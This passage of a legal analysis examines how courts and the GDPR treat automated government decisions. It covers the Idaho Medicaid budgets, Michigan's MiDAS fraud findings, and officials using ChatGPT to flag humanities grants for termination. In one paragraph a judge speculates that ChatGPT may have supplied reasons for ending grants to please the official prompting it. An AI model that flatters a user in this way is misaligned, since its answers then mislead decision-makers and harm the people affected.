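When appeals are slow, reviewing cases before benefits are cut is worth the cost if the program is wrong in more than 1.5 percent of them. When appeals are prompt, the error rate has to exceed about 12 percent. These thresholds depend heavily on how many errors the reviewers catch. If they mostly rubber-stamp the output and catch only 5 percent of the errors, the threshold with slow appeals rises to 15 percent.

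A letter that explains the cut clearly may be a cheaper remedy than review. Suppose that appeals still take a year, but a clear explanation raises the share of wrongly cut claimants who appeal from half to 95 percent. The average harm would fall from $16,000 to $12,400. Across 1,000 wrongful cuts, that would save claimants $3.6 million, for little more than the cost of rewriting the letter.

The calculation leaves out the agency's spending on appeals, some of which early review would avoid, and the benefits the agency would pay to ineligible people while reviewers worked. It also omits the value of fair treatment for its own sake, which the Supreme Court has recognized as a purpose of due process. The greatest practical difficulty is that a court needs at least a rough estimate of the error rate, and agencies often have not measured it.

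### Idaho's care budgets

Idaho's Medicaid program pays for the care of developmentally disabled adults who live outside institutions. About 3,600 people were receiving this care when several of them sued the state in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. Every year an assessor visited each participant and filled in a six-page form about their needs, such as help with eating or using the toilet. Software converted the answers into an annual budget that the participant's care plan could not exceed. For one participant, the software started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments.

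Idaho's notices of lower budgets did not explain the reductions. The ACLU of Idaho's *Class Action Complaint* alleged that the state cut budgets by as much as 42 percent, using a method the state itself called secret. The state argued that merely calculating a lower budget did not deprive anyone of property. Willamette Law Online's case summary, *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), reports that the federal appeals court nevertheless upheld an order barring the state from reducing budgets without proper notice.

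In its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho then examined the software itself. The state had built its formula from past records, but many were wrong or incomplete, including one that listed a budget of $24 million. The state could use only 733 of the 3,512 records it started with. It knew it should recalibrate the formula annually but had not. One official estimated that the formula produced inadequate budgets for up to 10 percent of participants, and another estimated that about 15 percent might need more.

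The state had once let staff reconsider the budgets the software set, and they raised 62 percent of those they reconsidered. If staff mainly reconsidered budgets that participants had complained about, the error rate for all budgets would have been lower. The state also pointed out that the average participant spent less than her budget allowed. Judge Lynn Winmill replied that this did not help the hundreds of people whose budgets were too small.

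The judge held that the software was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property, in violation of due process. The appeal process could not make up for this. A manager could raise a budget only if a participant's "health and safety" required it, but no law or regulation defined the phrase, and the state did not explain refusals. Hearing officers could send a case back but could not change a budget. They also refused to let participants use the assessor's scoring booklet as evidence because its publisher wanted it kept confidential, even though a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Many participants could not read the notices, and the state did not pay anyone specifically to help them appeal.

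The court gave the state 90 days to submit four plans: to let participants see and use the relevant parts of the booklet, to find each of them a competent helper for an appeal, to define "health and safety", and to improve the software and test it regularly. The judge also rejected the state's latest draft notice because an assessor could tick a box saying that she had "verified" a change without explaining how.

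The parties settled later in 2016. According to the ACLU of Idaho's page on *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state still had no fair new system when the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work.

### Houston's secret teacher scores

A public job also counts as property under the Due Process Clause if the employee's contract or state law protects it. From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated many of its teachers with software from the private company SAS. The software compared the growth in their students' test scores with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A teacher who scored below −2 received the lowest rating, so scores of −2.01 and −1.99 led to different ratings even though the teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between them.

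The district wanted to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it made low scores an official reason for not renewing contracts. Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of the students linked to them. But SAS kept its code secret even from the district, which did not check the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access than any teacher had. If the district found a mistake, it would not promptly correct the score, because SAS would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district. The district would have to pay again, and other teachers' scores might change.

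The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), compared Houston's teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. An appeals court had held that due process entitled the controllers to test their urine samples independently, but the samples no longer existed. The teachers likewise needed a way to check their scores. SAS could keep its trade secrets, but if it did, the district could not use the scores to dismiss people.

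The court's ruling let the teachers' procedural claim proceed to trial but did not finally decide it, and the parties settled later that year. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement ended dismissals based on these scores because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

The opinion gave no error rate, and its procedural ruling concerned only whether the software had calculated each score correctly by its own method. The teachers also argued that the scores measured teaching poorly, but they lost that claim because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" as long as the tools are rational. An authority could therefore satisfy this ruling with a crude score if people could check it. The Idaho court went further and required the state to improve the formula itself.

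### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. MiDAS also searched records from up to six years before its launch. One of its methods spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter. In an example from a later court opinion, a woman receives benefits in January and earns $1,300 in a new job in March. The program treats her as having earned $100 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, so her January benefits look improper.

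MiDAS then automatically sent a questionnaire that did not mention the agency's reasons for suspicion. It asked whether the person had intentionally given false information, and why she believed she was entitled to benefits. She could choose from eight answers to the second question, but none said that she had been eligible. MiDAS found fraud if she did not reply within ten days. It also found fraud if she chose "I needed the money" or either of two other answers, even if she had denied intentionally giving false information.

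The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment and interest. At those rates, a $400 overpayment could become a debt of $3,232 after four years. The agency collected by seizing tax refunds and garnishing wages. It sent many letters to old addresses, and state auditors found that over 90 percent of calls to the number printed on its decisions went unanswered. Patti Cahoo, after whom the main lawsuit is named, discovered a debt of $34,475 on her credit report while preparing to file for bankruptcy.

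The best-known error figure comes from the claimants' complaint, which alleged that Michigan's Auditor General had reviewed more than 22,000 of the fraud findings and found no fraud in 93 percent of them. That figure is now in doubt, and the claimants later argued that at least half of 67,740 findings were wrong. Even a 50 percent error rate would be far above the thresholds in the invented example.

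In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit considered whether agency officials had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. At this early stage, the court had to accept the claimants' allegations, including the 93 percent figure. It applied the *Mathews* factors and held that people had a clearly established right to notice and a hearing before the state took their benefits, wages or tax refunds. The officials argued that MiDAS had made the false findings, but the court replied that they had set up the program and enforced its results, and that they could not escape liability merely by using a new technology.

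In 2021 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found the questionnaire plainly inadequate. Its *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* explained that the agency could have corrected the questionnaire cheaply by adding a basic reason for its suspicion. The court denied immunity to two supervisors who might have been responsible for the forms.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). By then only four claimants remained, and the evidence showed that none of them had lost ongoing payments because of MiDAS. Its fraud accusations concerned benefits they had already received. They had 30 days to protest, and the agency took money or refused new benefits only months or years later. No earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unconstitutional, so the supervisors were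 immune. The court did not decide whether the forms themselves violated due process.

Judge Alice Batchelder dissented because she thought the claimants had suffered the deprivation as soon as MiDAS issued its findings. The 30 days would have been little use to anyone who never saw the letter. The majority acknowledged the problems with delivery, but nobody had presented evidence that these two supervisors were responsible for them.

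### Did any court require a human to decide first?

None of these rulings required a person to make the first decision. *Goldberg* required a hearing before payments stopped, but did not specify who or what must first propose stopping them. In Idaho, the court ordered the state to improve its software, not to have people set the budgets. Houston's teachers already had a right to a human hearing, but it was of little use while nobody could check the scores. The Sixth Circuit wrote in 2023 that "Technology has nothing to do with it" and that it would have reached the same result if staff had run the whole process. It also thought it made no sense to let a program make fraud findings, which depend on a person's intent, but this was a comment on policy, not a rule of constitutional law.

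The U.S. Department of Labor went further. It gives Michigan money to run its unemployment program, on conditions set by Congress. In September 2015, a department official warned the state that a fraud determination "may not be made by an automated system", and that November the department formally found violations of federal law. In later guidance, it told states that they must hear from a person before establishing that they overpaid her, and that the Computer Matching Act separately requires notice when they use certain federal data. Michigan had switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and a spokesman later said that trained staff investigated and decided every fraud case, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*.

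Where *Goldberg* applies, due process can give a claimant who objects in time a hearing with a person before her payments stop. If she does not object, the program's decision can stand without human review. Courts have assumed that a person will conduct the hearing, so they have not had to decide whether a second program could.

Design A would probably fail under these rulings. The letter tells the woman that her condition has improved, but not which answer or medical code produced that finding. The agency could keep the program if it wrote to her before stopping the payment, identified the information that had changed, and let her see it. It would also have to give her a prompt way to correct a mistake with someone who had the power to restore the benefit.

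### Rules inside the software

In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against an algorithm that had reduced an amputee's home care because he had no "foot problems." The court ruled this way because the agency had probably not given the public adequate notice of the new method under the state's rulemaking law. The claimants did not need to show that the algorithm was inaccurate. A rulemaking challenge can protect everyone subject to a program at once, but an agency may be able to adopt the same program again after publishing it and considering comments. Due process would still apply to the individual cuts.

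Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that benefit software often decides individual cases and makes new rules at the same time. A hearing about one person's benefit may not reveal that programmers changed the rule for everyone, and a public comment period cannot correct a mistake in that person's file. Citron therefore proposed safeguards for both rulemaking and individual decisions. She argued that agencies should publish and test their code, and should not automate decisions that require discretion. She also argued that their software should keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, and that hearing officers who rely on its output should explain why.

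An audit trail would have helped the people MiDAS accused, because it could have shown that the program had spread a month's wages over a quarter. It would have been less useful to a Houston teacher, whose score also depended on the results of other teachers' students. She could not have checked it without their data.

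## What have federal courts done when an agency relied on a machine?

A federal agency's decisions must satisfy both due process and arbitrary-and-capricious review under the APA. Judges have long applied the arbitrary-and-capricious test to the computer models behind agencies' rules, but seldom to software that sorts individual cases. In the best-known recent case, officials used a chatbot while ending more than 1,400 humanities grants, and the judge ruled against the government on other grounds.

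### What counts as an adequate reason

The leading case on arbitrary-and-capricious review is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1981 the federal highway safety agency had withdrawn a rule that would have required carmakers to install airbags or automatic seatbelts. Most carmakers had planned to install automatic belts that passengers could detach, and the agency no longer expected these to do much good. The Supreme Court found this reasoning inadequate, partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone.

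Under *State Farm*, an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. It acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to reflect expertise. A judge may not overturn a decision merely because she would have chosen differently. Courts apply this test to informal adjudication as well as to rules.

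Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a court can uphold an agency's order only on the grounds the agency relied on when it issued the order. The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a utility company's managers benefit from shares they bought while the company was reorganizing, because it believed earlier court decisions about trustees required this. The Supreme Court read those decisions differently. The Commission's lawyers also defended the order on the basis of the agency's own experience, but the Court would not consider that defense because the Commission had not relied on it at the time. The Commission reconsidered the case, reached the same result on the new ground, and won in 1947.

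Suppose the woman with the spinal injury sues over design A, in which a program stopped her benefit and nobody opened her file. Under *Chenery*, the agency would have to defend the reason it acted on, not one that an engineer worked out after she sued. Under *State Farm*, that reason would have to follow from facts about her. But if she won, the agency could usually decide again and explain itself better.

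### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The opinion in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* describes in unusual detail how federal officials used a large language model to help make decisions about particular people. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholarship, archives and museums. Its chairperson decides on grants, normally after outside experts, agency staff and a council that includes 26 private citizens have reviewed the applications. In April 2025 the government ended more than 1,400 existing grants, worth over $100 million, within three days. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grantees sued, and Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for them on 7 May 2026.

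In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) and "gender ideology". Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) went through the grants awarded since President Biden took office and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. In March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh took over the review. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body that Trump had created to cut spending, and neither had worked in government or administered grants before. Fox had already searched the project descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "equality", and had sorted grants into lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

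Fox then used ChatGPT to look for reasons to end grants that the staff had rated as not applicable. He entered each project's short description from the staff's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to "Respond factually in less than 120 characters" and "Begin with 'Yes.' or 'No.' followed by a brief explanation." Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. ChatGPT had only the short descriptions, and Fox and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications or the material NEH staff had produced in assessing them.

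Almost any humanities project relates to diversity in some way, so a question containing the words "at all" was likely to produce many positive answers. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, because the work would preserve the period's architecture and culture. It also answered yes for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans, but no for a program for veterans and others in West Texas, on the ground that it "focuses on veterans".

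Fox copied the answers into the lists he gave Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman. Nobody told McDonald that they came from ChatGPT. He later testified that he had not known this and did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing grants to end. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare projects whose "DEI Rationale" showed no connection with DEI, but added "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation and spared only about 40 Biden-era grants, mostly for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

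DOGE staff wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's signature and sent them from an address outside the agency. McDonald had allowed them to use his name. One version of the letter told grantees that their projects no longer served the agency's priorities and that their grants did not comply with the agreed terms. DOGE had not checked whether any grantee had broken those terms. The letter mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT.

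Some grantees had planned their work around the grants. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor at Pennsylvania State University, had won $60,000 to write a book about a 1962 temple theft. According to her complaint, the NEH had required her to take a year's leave.

ChatGPT did not determine every outcome. The government labeled 1,057 of the grants as related to DEI and ended several hundred others because they dated from the Biden administration, so a grant could be ended even if ChatGPT had answered "no." When ChatGPT answered "yes," it often gave DOGE's staff a reason for a result they already wanted, since Fox testified that he was looking for more grants to end.

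### How the prompt came to light

The government first gave the court an administrative record of 27 documents, all from the NEH. None of them showed that anyone had used ChatGPT or searched for keywords. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, lists the number of documents as 23.

On 18 December 2025 McMahon ruled that this was not the whole record. DOGE's staff had helped choose the grants, so the record also had to include their files and those of other agencies that took part. The Clearinghouse notes that the missing material included a shared spreadsheet that officials from different agencies could edit during the review. Without such documents, McMahon could not tell who had selected the grants or how, so she could not apply the *State Farm* test, or check under *Chenery* whether the reasons the government gave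 in court were the ones on which it had acted.

Four days later McMahon (2025), in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, called the record "far from complete" and found that the government had not reviewed the relevant files in good faith. According to *The Authors Guild v. NEH* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2026), she ordered the government to search the files thoroughly by 16 January and to let the plaintiffs question four officials under oath by the end of that month. The *Morgan* cases usually protect officials from such questions, but here the government had produced no explanation from the time of the decision, and the plaintiffs were also making constitutional claims about officials' motives.

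The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, including spreadsheets that listed ChatGPT's answers beside the project descriptions. It withheld 96 other documents that it considered privileged, but McMahon ordered it to hand those over too.

On this reasoning, an agency that uses a chatbot to choose which grants or benefits to end must include the prompts and answers in the record. The rule has little value if officials delete them. Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had used the messaging app Signal, and the plaintiffs asked McMahon to penalize the government for messages that were no longer available. She refused because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone meant to keep them out of the case. ChatGPT's answers survived because Fox had copied them into spreadsheets, but a claimant whose case depended on a deleted chat could be much worse off.

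### The grounds of the judgment

McMahon held that the mass termination violated the First Amendment, violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and exceeded DOGE's authority.

The First Amendment holding depended on whose speech the grants supported. When the government speaks for itself, it can choose what to say and pay others to help say it. But Congress created the NEH to support independent scholarship, so the government could not end a grant just because it disliked the viewpoint it saw in the project. McMahon found that the government had done this when it ended grants for their perceived connection with DEI, and that it had also penalized grantees for their perceived association with the previous president.

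The equal protection claim was about how officials had selected the grants. One documentary was about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, and ChatGPT had labeled it DEI because the massacre had affected Black civil rights. When lawyers asked Fox why that made the film DEI, he answered, "It's focused on a singular race." Courts almost never allow the government to choose on that basis. The government argued that it was promoting merit and reducing waste. But nobody at DOGE had compared the projects' merits, and McMahon held that a project's focus on a race or religion measured neither merit nor waste.

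DOGE also had no legal power to end the grants, because Congress had given authority over them to the NEH's chairperson. In his executive orders, Trump told DOGE to advise agency heads, and he could not have given it powers that Congress had withheld. In another case, the government's lawyers had described DOGE's authority to the Supreme Court as "purely advisory."

The judgment was not based on arbitrary-and-capricious review, although some press coverage said it was. An earlier ruling may have caused the confusion. In July 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) had temporarily suspended the terminations after finding that the plaintiffs would probably succeed under both the First Amendment and the APA.

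By the time of the final judgment, it was unclear whether McMahon could hear the APA claims at all. Under the Tucker Act, larger contract claims against the federal government go to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally cannot set aside an unlawful decision. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court indicated that some APA challenges to grant terminations belong in that court. McMahon held that she could still decide whether the government had violated the Constitution or acted without authority. Because those claims entitled the plaintiffs to the same relief, she postponed the APA claims until the Supreme Court rules on that issue.

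McMahon did not decide the plaintiffs' APA arguments, so her judgment is not authority for the view that an agency acts arbitrarily when it relies on a chatbot's answers without checking them. The arguments do look strong. DOGE's staff had only short descriptions of the projects, so they had few facts to connect with their choices. They cited a failure to comply that nobody had investigated. Congress had also expressly told the NEH to support work on the culture of minority and tribal communities, which makes it hard to defend treating those subjects as a defect.

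### Blaming the chatbot

The government argued that if anyone had classified the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. It said Fox had used ChatGPT only to bring out relevant details in the descriptions, and called its answers an "intermediary step". McMahon replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument", because DOGE's staff had selected the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not name any grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason for calling it DEI. McMahon compared the argument to that of a lawyer who files a brief full of invented cases and blames the software for writing it.

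The Sixth Circuit had rejected a similar excuse in 2019, when Michigan officials blamed the program MiDAS for false findings of fraud. McMahon's ruling goes a little further. She held that an agency makes a program's classifications its own when it adopts them, so officials are responsible for a classification even if they do not know why the program made it.

More careful review would not necessarily have saved the terminations, because an official who reads every file still violates the Constitution if he applies an unconstitutional criterion. Fox did consider some of ChatGPT's answers when lawyers showed them to him, and he agreed with them. His agreement made the government's position worse because he was then personally defending the choice of grants by race.

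McMahon came closest to describing meaningful human review when she discussed McDonald, who had testified that he was "the final decider". She did not accept this, because he could not overrule DOGE or explain its choices, such as why it had kept a grant for an encyclopedia of Virginia. She wrote that a person who cannot give such explanations does not exercise "meaningful decisionmaking authority".

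That sentence would be useful to a claimant whose case an official had approved without understanding the software's recommendation. However, McMahon was deciding which of two human decision-makers, McDonald or DOGE, had ended the grants. If McDonald had used ChatGPT himself and accepted its answers without reading them, the objection that DOGE lacked authority would not have applied.

### The order and the appeal

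McMahon barred the government from giving effect to the terminations and ordered it to withdraw the letters, but she did not order it to pay the grants. The NEH may still act against a grantee on "lawful and individualized grounds", and the order does not forbid it to use ChatGPT.

The government appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, on 6 July 2026, and the Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in late August. The plaintiffs have a separate appeal about the closure of NEH offices and programs. ACLS, one of the associations that sued, said in *Federal judge rules to restore national endowment of the arts funding* (2026) that the court was due to hear that appeal on 29 May.

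The court could decide the government's appeal under the Tucker Act without answering the questions about ChatGPT. Courts are still working out what they may do about terminated grants. In August, in another case, an appeals court blocked a mass freeze on environmental and infrastructure grants but held that courts could not force agencies to pay them out (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants*).

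### A detention tool that never recommended release

An agency can also influence its own officials by changing the software that advises them. When Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests someone it wants to deport, its officers can often choose whether to detain or release the person while the case is pending. ICE used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to estimate whether the person was dangerous or likely to flee and to recommend what to do, but officers made the final decision. In 2017 ICE changed the program so that it never recommended release.

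ICE's New York office released about 47 percent of people rated as low-risk in the years before June 2017, and about 3 percent over the following two years. In *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020), detainees argued that the office had adopted an unwritten policy of detaining almost everyone, which ICE denied. Federal judge Alvin Hellerstein found that the detainees would probably succeed and issued a preliminary injunction against the policy. Immigration law required officers to assess each person individually, and an office that had already decided to detain people was not doing so.

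No one can tell from the figures how much of the change the software caused, because the Trump administration was also pressing ICE to detain more people. Hellerstein did not have to separate the two causes. The altered program was evidence that the agency had decided these cases in advance, but he did not hold that using such a program was unlawful in itself.

A rule requiring only a human decision-maker would not have helped these detainees, since they already had one. ICE was using a version of design C in which the program could recommend only one of the two lawful outcomes. Officers were formally free to disagree with it, but they hardly ever released anyone.

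### The foreign students' records

In spring 2025 ICE terminated the records of thousands of foreign students in SEVIS, the government database that tracks them. A student whose record is terminated can lose the right to work and risk deportation. Officials said in court that staff had run about 1.3 million names through an FBI index of criminal records, which produced roughly 6,400 matches. The index includes people who were arrested but never charged, or whose cases ended without a conviction.

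One of the students, Akshar Patel, had faced a reckless driving charge that prosecutors later dropped. His name was on a list of 734 students. About a day after receiving the list, an official replied with a short email telling colleagues to terminate them all.

Students sued across the country, and dozens of judges issued temporary orders in their favor. Federal regulations specify how a student can lose her status, and a crime counts only if a court has convicted her of a violent offense that carries a possible sentence of more than a year. A match in the FBI's index does not establish any of this, and it may not even show that the police arrested the right person.

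On 25 April 2025 the government announced that it would restore the records while it wrote a new policy. The following month Judge Jeffrey White, in the federal court for Northern California, issued a preliminary injunction that protected students nationwide. He found that the students would probably succeed in showing the terminations were arbitrary and capricious.

These cases come closer than the NEH judgment to applying *State Farm* to decisions that began with a computer. The matching program may have worked as designed, but the agency was wrong to treat a match as an answer to the legal question, which nobody had looked into for each student. An official's approval of the list did not supply the missing facts.

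The Computer Matching Act's verification rule would have been a natural source of protection for the students, but it is part of the Privacy Act, which generally covers only citizens and permanent residents. They had to rely instead on the APA and the regulations about their status. Most of their victories were preliminary, and many courts never had to reach a final decision because the government backed down quickly.

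### Does it matter whether anyone looked?

None of these judges held that federal law generally requires a human to make decisions or check a program's output. In *Velesaca* and the student cases, the duty to consider each person individually came from immigration law and its regulations. When a statute or regulation requires an individual assessment, an agency cannot meet that requirement by having an official approve whatever the software produces. The rulings are less helpful when no such requirement exists, and they come from trial courts, whose decisions do not bind other judges.

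Some of McMahon's most quotable remarks were unnecessary to her decision. She suggested that ChatGPT might have guessed that Fox wanted reasons to end grants and supplied them to please him. Nobody had tested this, and the wording of the prompt alone could explain many of the answers. She also observed that Fox and Cavanaugh had done no "meaningful review" of ChatGPT's reasons, but she was responding to the government's attempt to blame the software and did not say how much review would have been enough.

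A less extreme case would be harder to challenge. Suppose the NEH's chairman uses a language model to find grantees who have not filed a required financial report, and ends their grants without opening the files. He has the authority to act and is applying a neutral criterion, so none of the three grounds in McMahon's judgment would apply. The grantees would need to argue under *State Farm* that he had no adequate basis for relying on the model's output.

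A grantee whose report was in the agency's files would probably win, because the agency's explanation would contradict the evidence. Other grantees might also win if the agency had never tested the program. But if the agency had tested it carefully and kept the test results, and the reports really were missing, a court would probably find nothing arbitrary. The chairman's failure to read the files would make errors more likely, but under the APA a grantee would normally still have to identify a flaw in the agency's reasoning or evidence.

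## What does Article 22 forbid, and what does it allow?

Article 22 of the GDPR can help a European claimant who finds no flaw in the agency's reasoning. It applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. An authority may make such a decision only under one of three exceptions.

### What the article covers

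The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interprets "decision" broadly. In *SCHUFA* (2023), it held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Approvals, such as the automated grant of a disability benefit, are also decisions, and a claimant may want to contest one if the amount is too low.

The GDPR protects only human beings, so when a program rejects a permit application, a fisherman who applied in his own name can rely on Article 22 but a fishing company cannot.

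Article 22 covers decisions based on profiling, but it does not forbid profiling itself. An agency can score every claimant's risk of fraud without breaching Article 22 if inspectors then study the files and decide for themselves what to do.

Most decisions about benefits, permits and legal status have legal effects. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, gave the denial of housing benefit and of citizenship as examples in guidelines revised in 2018. Article 22 also covers decisions with a "similarly significant" effect, which leave a person's legal rights unchanged but have serious or lasting consequences. Putting a family at the bottom of a public housing waiting list might qualify. Selecting someone's tax return for a routine check probably would not, unless the tax office held back a refund in the meantime.

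### A right to object or a prohibition?

Under Article 22, people "have the right not to be subject to" these decisions. For years lawyers disagreed about whether a person had to invoke this right. If so, an agency could run design A until a claimant objected, with a program stopping benefits without anyone opening the file. If the right applied automatically, the agency needed an exception before it could switch the program on.

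The wording favored reading Article 22 as an individual right rather than a prohibition. The article is in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, next to the right to object to other uses of personal data. The EU adopted a directive for the police at the same time, which expressly requires member states to prohibit such automated decisions. The legislators could have used the same word in the GDPR if they had wanted a prohibition there too.

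The exceptions favored the second reading. One of them allows an automated decision if the person explicitly consents, which would be pointless if an agency could already automate decisions about everyone who stayed silent. People who consent also keep a right to human intervention, so if the general rule gave people only a chance to ask for a human, it would offer little more than the exception does.

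The Article 29 Working Party read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it. The CJEU adopted this reading in *SCHUFA*, describing the article as a prohibition in principle.

Whether Article 22 is a prohibition or only a right to object matters most for people who do not respond to official letters. Michigan's MiDAS program treated a failure to reply as fraud, although many of the letters had gone to old addresses. A right to object would not have helped people who never saw the letters. A prohibition protects them even if they do nothing, and a data protection authority can enforce it without a complaint.

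The GDPR does not make an unlawful automated decision void. The regulator can order the agency to stop using the program, and the claimant can seek compensation for the harm. National administrative law normally determines whether the decision to end her benefit stands.

### Contract, consent and authorizing laws

The first exception covers decisions necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person. The Working Party interpreted "necessary" narrowly. A company could not rely on the exception if it had an effective and less intrusive way to reach the same goal. It might rely on it if tens of thousands of people applied for one job and it could not practically sift the applications by hand. The exception is of little use to benefit agencies, because a claimant's entitlement comes from a statute.

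An agency might instead ask claimants for explicit consent, but the GDPR requires consent to be freely given. According to the regulation's recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret it, consent given to a public authority is unlikely to be free because of the imbalance of power. For example, a woman who needs her disability benefit to pay the rent can hardly refuse. Consent is more likely to be free if the agency offers a human decision that is just as quick and does not penalize anyone for choosing it.

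The exception that matters most to public authorities allows a solely automated decision if EU or national law authorizes it and lays down suitable measures to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. The law need not always be an act of parliament, but according to the recitals it must be clear and precise, and people must be able to foresee how it will apply to them. The recitals also refer to laws that "expressly" authorize such decisions, and give the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example.

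A statute that only tells an agency to pay disability benefits is therefore unlikely to be enough. If Congress has not mentioned automation, a US federal agency can argue that its general powers allow design A, but a European agency in the same position has no exception to rely on.

Article 22 leaves national legislatures much of the choice about which decisions to automate. It does not list the kinds of decision that a law may automate or limit automation to simple calculations, so a legislature could in principle authorize a program to judge whether someone is fit for work. The law would still have to contain suitable safeguards and respect fundamental rights.

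### Health and other sensitive data

Article 22(4) sets a stricter rule for decisions based on "special categories" of data. These include genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and information about health, ethnic origin, religious and political beliefs, trade union membership and sexual orientation. A controller may base a solely automated decision on such data only if the person has explicitly consented or a law permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. Both cases require suitable safeguards.

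The GDPR gives agencies other grounds for handling sensitive data, including one for social security, but Article 22(4) does not allow fully automated decisions on those grounds. A benefit agency in Leipzig might therefore be allowed to keep the medical report of the woman with the spinal injury and let an official read it, but not to let a program end her benefit because of it. For design A, the agency would need a law that authorizes the automated decision and meets the substantial public interest test. That law would have to be proportionate to its aim and include specific safeguards.

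Removing the doctor's report from the program's input might not solve the problem. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the CJEU held that publishing the name of an official's spouse or partner could involve sensitive data, because it could indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a record of disability payments could be sensitive data, because it could reveal something about the claimant's health.

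### Safeguards after the decision

When a controller relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to give the person at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. In the Working Party's view, the human reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the result, and must assess all the relevant data, including anything the person has added.

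These rights apply after the automated decision, and using them does not suspend it. The controller normally has a month to tell the person what it has done about her request, and can extend that by two months if the request is complex. In contrast, a welfare recipient protected by *Goldberg v. Kelly* gets a hearing before the state stops her payments. A European claimant would need to rely on national law for a similar protection.

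Article 22(3) does not cover decisions that a law authorizes; that law must supply its own safeguards. On the wording alone, a legislature might decide that an ordinary appeal, regular testing of the program or a ban on automated refusals was suitable, and omit any right to human intervention by the agency itself.

The CJEU's reasoning in *SCHUFA* leaves less room for this. Relying on the recitals, the Court indicated that the safeguards in an authorizing law must include the same three rights, along with sound statistical methods and steps to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. The Court was answering a German court's questions about a law on credit scores, so how the list applies to a simple tax calculation is open to argument. But a legislature that left out human intervention would take a considerable risk.

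### The right to an explanation

People also need to know how a program reached a result to contest it effectively. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. Lawyers disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result. The CJEU addressed the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025.

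A mobile phone company in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, CK, after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found that CK was not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the check, and in 2019 an Austrian federal court held that it had not done so adequately. CK tried to enforce that ruling, but the Vienna city administration decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough. CK appealed to a Vienna court, which asked the CJEU what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose.

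The CJEU held that people can require a controller to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data to reach a particular result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would satisfy this requirement. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

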